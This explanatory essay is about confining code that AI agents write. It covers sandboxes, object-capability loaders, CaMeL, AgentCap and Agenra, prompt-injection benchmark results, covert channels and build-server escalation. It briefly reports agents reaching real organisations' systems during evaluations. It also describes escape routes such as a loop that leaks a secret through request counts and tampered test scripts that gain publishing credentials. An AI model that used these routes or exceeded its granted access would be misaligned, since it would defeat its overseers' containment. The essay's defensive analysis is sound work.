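The simplest way to confine a program is total isolation, which forbids it to call any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical, because even a request to the operating system is a call. His alternative lets a confined program call trusted programs, such as the operating system, which must not leak the data or help a confined program leak it. Any other program it calls must also be confined, because otherwise it could get around its limits by calling an unconfined one.

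### Proof by induction on generations of code

The first piece of generated code is generation 0. If code in one generation creates new code that then runs, the new code belongs to the next generation. For example, if `clean.py` is generation 0, a script that it writes and starts is generation 1, and a string that the script passes to `exec` is generation 2.

For each piece of code `c`, let `limit(c)` be the set of effects that the boundary allows it to cause. The boundary is whatever software enforces the limits. Let `A` be the limit of the first piece of code. The argument has four premises:

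1. Every effect that `c` causes directly goes through the boundary, which stops anything outside `limit(c)`.
2. If `c` creates `d`, then `limit(d)` contains nothing that is not in `limit(c)`.
3. When a helper, meaning a program outside the boundary, acts on a request from `c`, it causes only effects in `limit(c)`.
4. No piece of generated code can change the limits or switch the boundary off.

The claim is that no code in any generation causes an effect outside `A`. The first step is to show that every piece of code has a limit inside `A`:

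```text
Generation 0:     the limit is A itself.

Generation n+1:   suppose every limit in generation n is inside A.
                  Any code d in generation n+1 has a creator c in generation n.
                  By premise 2, limit(d) is inside limit(c),
                  and limit(c) is inside A, so limit(d) is inside A.
```

By induction, this is true of every generation. Premises 1 and 3 ensure that every effect, direct or through a helper, is within the limit of the code that caused it, and therefore within `A`. Premise 4 ensures that the limits stay in force throughout the run.

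As with the interpreter U described earlier, the proof does not depend on the text of the code. All four premises concern software that exists before the run. But it does not show that the effects in `A` are harmless or that the code will work as intended.

### Mediation and inheritance in an operating system

A process can compute freely in its own memory, but it has to make a system call to the kernel to delete a file or send data. The kernel is a natural place to limit what code can do because it receives the same kind of request whether a script deletes a file by calling `os.remove`, starting `rm` or running machine code that it has just generated.

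Landlock, a Linux feature, lets a process give up access to files. The kernel then applies the restriction to that process and every process it starts, and none of them can lift the restriction. For file access, this meets the first two premises and much of the fourth. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex also cover the processes that a command starts.

On an ordinary Unix system, the builder of a sandbox has to take authority away because, as Miller points out, a new process can do more through system calls than its parent process chose to allow. He contrasts this with systems such as KeyKOS and EROS, where a program can use only objects to which it already has access. If the builder forgets an item on Unix, the script keeps authority it should not have. The same mistake on KeyKOS leaves the script without something it needs, so the task fails, which is usually easier to notice.

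Unix can also hand over access piece by piece. Miller and Shapiro compare the copy command `cp`, which must be able to open any file the user might name, with this command:

```sh
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The shell opens both files and passes the open files to `cat`. `cat` needs only these, so it could still do this job if the system removed the rest of its file access. A harness could treat `clean.py` the same way by giving it access to one directory instead of a path and the user's full rights.

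The premise about helpers is easy to overlook. A sandboxed script may have permission only to send messages to one local service, but if that service runs with administrator rights and starts other programs on request, the script has much of the administrator's authority. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it is tricked into misusing its authority, and Jin and colleagues list this problem among the main threats to agents. The remedy is to block the connection or have the service check each request against the caller's limits.

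A remote computer can be a helper too. If a network filter allows the script to reach one host, the script's authority includes everything that host will do for it. A server that only supplies software packages adds little to that authority, but one that also accepts uploads could receive Ana's files, because the filter doesn't restrict what the script sends to an allowed host.

### Boundaries inside a programming language

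In an object-capability language, a program can use an object only if it holds a reference to it, and it cannot forge references. Miller lists four ways one object, Bob, can get a reference to another, Carol: Bob may have it from the start, Bob may create Carol, Bob's creator may supply it, or an object that can already reach both may pass it on. Code with no connection to the network therefore cannot obtain one unless something that already has one supplies it. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity", a rule that serves the same purpose as the second and third premises.

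New code enters such a system through a loader, which takes the code and a table of the objects it may use:

```text
load(text, { remove: removeFromBuild })
```

The text can affect the outside world only by calling `remove`, whatever it contains. In Miller's example, Max writes a calculator program and Cassie starts it with only the objects she chooses, so she does not have to read the code or trust Max. If Max instead offered her a calculator that was already running, she could not tell what it was connected to. With a coding agent, the model takes Max's place and the harness takes Cassie's, so the harness has to start the code itself.

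The guarantee fails if the loader adds anything the caller did not supply. Miller calls such additions "magic names". He explains that Java is not an object-capability language partly because a caller cannot override the names of some system classes that provide authority.

Python's `exec` looks similar but does not provide the same protection:

```python
exec(text, {"remove": remove_from_build})
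```

Python automatically adds its built-in functions to the table, including the one that imports modules, so the generated code can still import `os` and delete other files. Leaving out the built-in functions does not make the call safe either, because code can use reflection to reach other objects from the ones it has.

WebAssembly is closer to Miller's loader, because a module can reach files or the network only through its imports, the outside functions that the surrounding program supplies. If the only import deletes a named file from the build directory, the module can do nothing else to files. Programmers can also compile the Python interpreter to WebAssembly. A script can then change anything inside the interpreter, but it can affect things outside only through the interpreter's imports.

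These techniques can also make authority temporary. Miller describes a "caretaker", an object that passes on requests until somebody disables it. In JavaScript it could look like this:

```js
function caretaker(remove) {
  let enabled = true;
  return {
    use: name => { if (enabled) remove(name); },
    stop: () => { enabled = false; }
  };
}
```

The harness gives the script `use` and keeps `stop` for itself. After the harness calls `stop`, the script still has permission to call `use`, but it no longer has authority to delete files. To rely on this, someone must read the caretaker's code but need not read the script. The script's environment must also give it no other route to the files.

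### A restricted interpreter for model-written code

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies such limits to programs that a language model writes. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe how it divides the work between two models. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A "quarantined" model reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts data from it. A simplified plan for paying a bill might be:

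```python
bill = read_file("bill.txt")
payee = extract(bill, "account number")
send_money(payee, 98)
```

An attacker who controls the bill can change the value of `payee` but cannot add a line to the plan, because the model that writes the plan does not read the bill. CaMeL also labels each value with where it came from and who may access it. Before `send_money` runs, a policy function for that tool checks the labels and can refuse a payee that came from an untrusted file. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they describe data, unlike Miller's capabilities, which are references that let a program act on an object.

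An interpreter of this kind meets the first premise as long as a plan can affect the outside world only through tool calls. However, it makes agents less flexible. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL by default blocks any tool call whose arguments depend on untrusted data, and agents using it completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hidden instructions. They attribute many of the failures to this strictness, since some untrusted data is riskier than other untrusted data. They also note that CaMeL treats the user's first message as trusted and does not check the agent's final text to the user.

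### AgentCap and limited delegation

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a separate digital token for each action an agent proposes. The token names the agent, action, resource and declared purpose, and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. In the paper's banking policy, for example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment. The agent must first hold a token for checking the balance, and the recipient must not come only from untrusted text.

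An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent in the same session. AgentCap accepts the new token only if it meets these conditions, where a prime marks the new token's values:

```text
action' = action        resource' = resource
uses' ≤ uses            expiry' ≤ expiry
further delegations' < further delegations
```

This applies the second premise to agents rather than to code. But each condition compares only one child with its parent, so the conditions alone would let an agent with one payment left create two children that could each make one payment. To limit the total, all the tokens must share a counter. The induction has the same gap, because `A` records which effects are possible but not how many times they can happen.

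Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks hidden in tool results:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
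| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the table does not show how much the results vary. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies themselves from descriptions of the tools and tasks, and did not change them during the tests. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because a policy did not protect an argument or label a source as untrusted. Others were meant only to make the agent give a particular written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent.

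AgentCap's guarantee assumes that an attacker cannot bypass its checks on tool calls. Like the gate in NOMOS, AgentCap does not check what a script does after the interpreter starts, so the interpreter would need a sandbox as well.

### Agenra and authority that runs out

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, study permissions that an agent uses up, such as permission to send one message. Changing these permissions can have unexpected effects. Suppose a policy has two entries, and each deletion uses up the first entry that fits:

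```text
1. Delete B once.
2. Delete A once.
```

The agent can delete A and then B. Suppose a maintainer broadens the first entry to "Delete A or B once." If the agent deletes A, it uses up the first entry and can no longer delete B, so a legitimate task fails. It could also delete A a second time if something recreated it, which was previously forbidden.

Agenra checks whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one did. In a test of 51 changes, it approved all 21 that preserved every old sequence and none of the 30 that would have broken one. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the changes and say that the set does not represent ordinary maintenance. A revised policy can preserve every old sequence and still be unsafe. In a task that allowed one message, for example, raising the limit to two preserved the old sequences but also permitted a second message.

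While an agent is running, Agenra checks each call with a core written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove facts about their programs. In one set of trials, fixed attacks led an unprotected Qwen-based agent to send a confidential report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra and a simpler, hand-coded guard each reduced this to zero. The agent completed only five of the 20 tasks under attack, with or without a guard. These trials therefore support checking calls outside the model, but they don't show a benefit from Agenra's extra machinery.

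Agenra's proofs also assume that code cannot get around the core. Shivakumar and colleagues state that the boundary around their Python interface "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". If an agent's script ran in the same process, it could interfere with the unproven Python that surrounds the core, even though the proofs about the core would still hold. The application must also declare each tool's effects accurately. In one test, Agenra allowed a batch tool to perform a deletion that was missing from the tool's declaration.

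### Mistakes in the boundary

People can also set a boundary incorrectly, for example by leaving a sandbox's settings file in a folder that the script can edit, or by allowing a connection to a service without realising how much the service can do. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both described agents that had reached real organisations' systems during evaluations, OpenAI in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic in a disclosure about its cybersecurity tests.

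Such failures do not contradict the induction, because one of its premises was false. But they show that a claim about a product requires evidence that its boundary works as described. An analyser can help by examining the text of the harness, the policy and the settings before the run, rather than the generated code.

Both AgentCap and Agenra include tools for checking policies. AgentCap's analyser found a rule for deleting customer records that no agent could use, because its conditions contradicted each other. It also checks whether a policy would let an agent both read sensitive data and send messages outside. Shivakumar and colleagues made 67 systematic alterations to policies, and their analysis found forbidden actions in seven of the altered policies. Such tools can find inconsistencies and known dangers, but somebody still has to specify what the policy should forbid.

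### `clean.py` under three sets of limits

To see how much the limits matter, suppose Ana's home folder contains 50,000 files, of which 2,000 are in her project's workspace and 40 are in its build directory. She wants to delete 25 of those 40, which are old files in `build/old`. A network filter lets her computer reach only one host, which accepts uploads.

The original `clean.py` reads a directory path from a configuration file and deletes that directory. Under the first arrangement, a checker approves the script's text, and the script then runs with all of Ana's rights. The second has no text check but runs the script in a sandbox that confines it to the workspace and the permitted host. The third blocks the network and lets the script change files only in the build directory, but the script can still read its own text, its configuration file and Python's libraries.

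| Arrangement | Most files it could delete | Most files it could send to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on the text, with all of Ana's rights | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Workspace sandbox, with one host | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Build directory alone, with no network | 40 | 0 |

If the configuration file contains the path of Ana's home folder, the script deletes everything in that folder under the first arrangement, but the operating system blocks the deletion under the other two. If the file contains the path of the workspace, the workspace sandbox allows the deletion. Restricting the script to the build directory limits the loss to 40 files, 98% fewer than with the workspace sandbox. Ana wanted at most 15 of these, and she can probably recreate them by rebuilding the project.

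Ranking the arrangements by average loss can give a different order from ranking them by worst case. Suppose one script in 1,000 is faulty, each faulty script deletes everything it can, and the text check catches 90% of them. On average, 1,000 scripts would delete 5,000 files under the text rule, 2,000 under the workspace sandbox and 40 with access to the build directory alone. If the text check caught 99%, its average would fall to 500, lower than the workspace sandbox's, but its worst case would still be 50,000. These averages would be of little use if an attacker could keep trying scripts until one passed the check.

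The two methods work well together because checking scripts makes failures rarer and limiting their access reduces the damage from each failure. If they can access only the build directory and the check catches 90% of faulty scripts, the average loss is four files per 1,000 scripts.

### Harm within the authority a task needs

Limiting what code can do cannot prevent harm that requires only the permissions the task needs. If Ana's only copy of a finished release is in the build directory, a script allowed to delete old build files there could also delete the release. Tallam and Miller give the example of a sandbox that permits email. An agent that has to send messages can also send private data in a message that looks ordinary.

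Often the authority is wider than the task requires. The harness could give `clean.py` access only to `build/old`, or replace deletion with a function that moves files to a holding folder for a week. An agent that pays bills needs to send money, but not to every account. AgentCap narrows this authority by checking where the recipient's account number came from, without analysing any code.

A request to delete a file still does not show whether Ana wants to keep it. Reading the script and its data helps here, because a person who sees that the target is `build/release` can stop the run. A checker can also compare the target with the original request. Both can miss mistakes, but a missed mistake can damage only what the boundary leaves exposed.

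### Information that leaves through permitted actions

Under the workspace sandbox, `clean.py` may read 2,000 files and contact one host. Each permission can be reasonable on its own, but together they let the script send all the files to the host. A policy can forbid the combination, as AgentCap's rules can for an agent's tokens. A harness could also download packages in one process and handle private files in another, as long as the second process cannot pass anything back to the first.

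Lampson lists several less obvious routes that could still leak data after the obvious ones are blocked. A service could encode data in the bill it sends, or in how heavily it uses the computer. It could also use the locks that stop two programs from opening a file at once, which let it signal a second program without either one writing to the file. The service opens the file to signal 1 or leaves it closed to signal 0, and the second program reads the signal by trying to open the file.

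Lampson used the term "covert channels" for channels that nobody intended for communication, such as the computer's workload. Even at one bit per second, a script could leak a 256-bit encryption key through such a channel in just over four minutes. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 response that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels appeared to require an unreasonable loss of performance. Miller's definition of authority excludes covert channels.

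CaMeL's labels have a similar gap. Tallam and Miller give this example:

```python
for i in range(secret):
    fetch("ping")
```

Anyone who counts the requests learns the secret's value, even though the requests do not contain it. A boundary that checks each request separately would find nothing wrong. A static analyser could find that the number of requests depends on `secret`, because it can analyse the whole loop.

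Information flow is therefore a strong reason to read the code as well as limit what it can do. Tallam and Miller recommend that models write plans in a simpler language, with bounded loops and no reflection, so that an analyser can track how secrets affect the results. For `clean.py`, removing network access is much easier, since deleting files does not require it. That would not work for a script that needs both private data and an outside service.

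### Code that runs later with more authority

The script's 40 build files may include compiled programs. If `clean.py` can write to the directory, it can replace `build/app` with a different program. This changes nothing outside the build directory at first. But if Ana runs `build/app` the next day, the replacement runs with all of her rights and can delete her thesis.

An operating system usually gives a new process the limits of the process that starts it, regardless of who wrote the program. The second premise can therefore hold for every process that the script starts but fail for code that the script writes and someone else starts. A narrower limit would help here, because `clean.py` only needs to delete files. Ordinary Unix permissions cannot set this limit, since the right to delete files from a folder also allows a program to create files there. Landlock has separate rights for deleting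 and creating files.

A coding agent's main job, by contrast, is often to write programs for other people to run. Many projects use a build server, which automatically compiles and tests each new version and may also hold the passwords needed to publish the software. Suppose an agent in a tight sandbox changes a test script that the build server later runs. If the test has access to those passwords, the agent's code can now publish a release.

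One remedy is to apply the original limits to the later run too. The build server can test new code in a sandbox that contains no passwords and use a separate process to publish approved releases. Labels that record where code came from can help the server choose the right limits. These labels can be lost when people copy code or when an agent summarises it in long-term memory. Suresh and Gao leave tracking information through an agent's memory to future work.

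The limits have to be loosened eventually if the program needs more authority than the agent that wrote it had. For example, an online shop has to read its customer records, even though the agent that wrote its software did not need access to them. Before giving such a program more authority, its owner has to judge what the code will do with it. People can read the code, static analysers can look for flaws, and the owner can also use any suitable property that a load-time check guarantees. There is usually more time for this than during an agent's session, and the owner can make sure that the version people approved is the version that runs.
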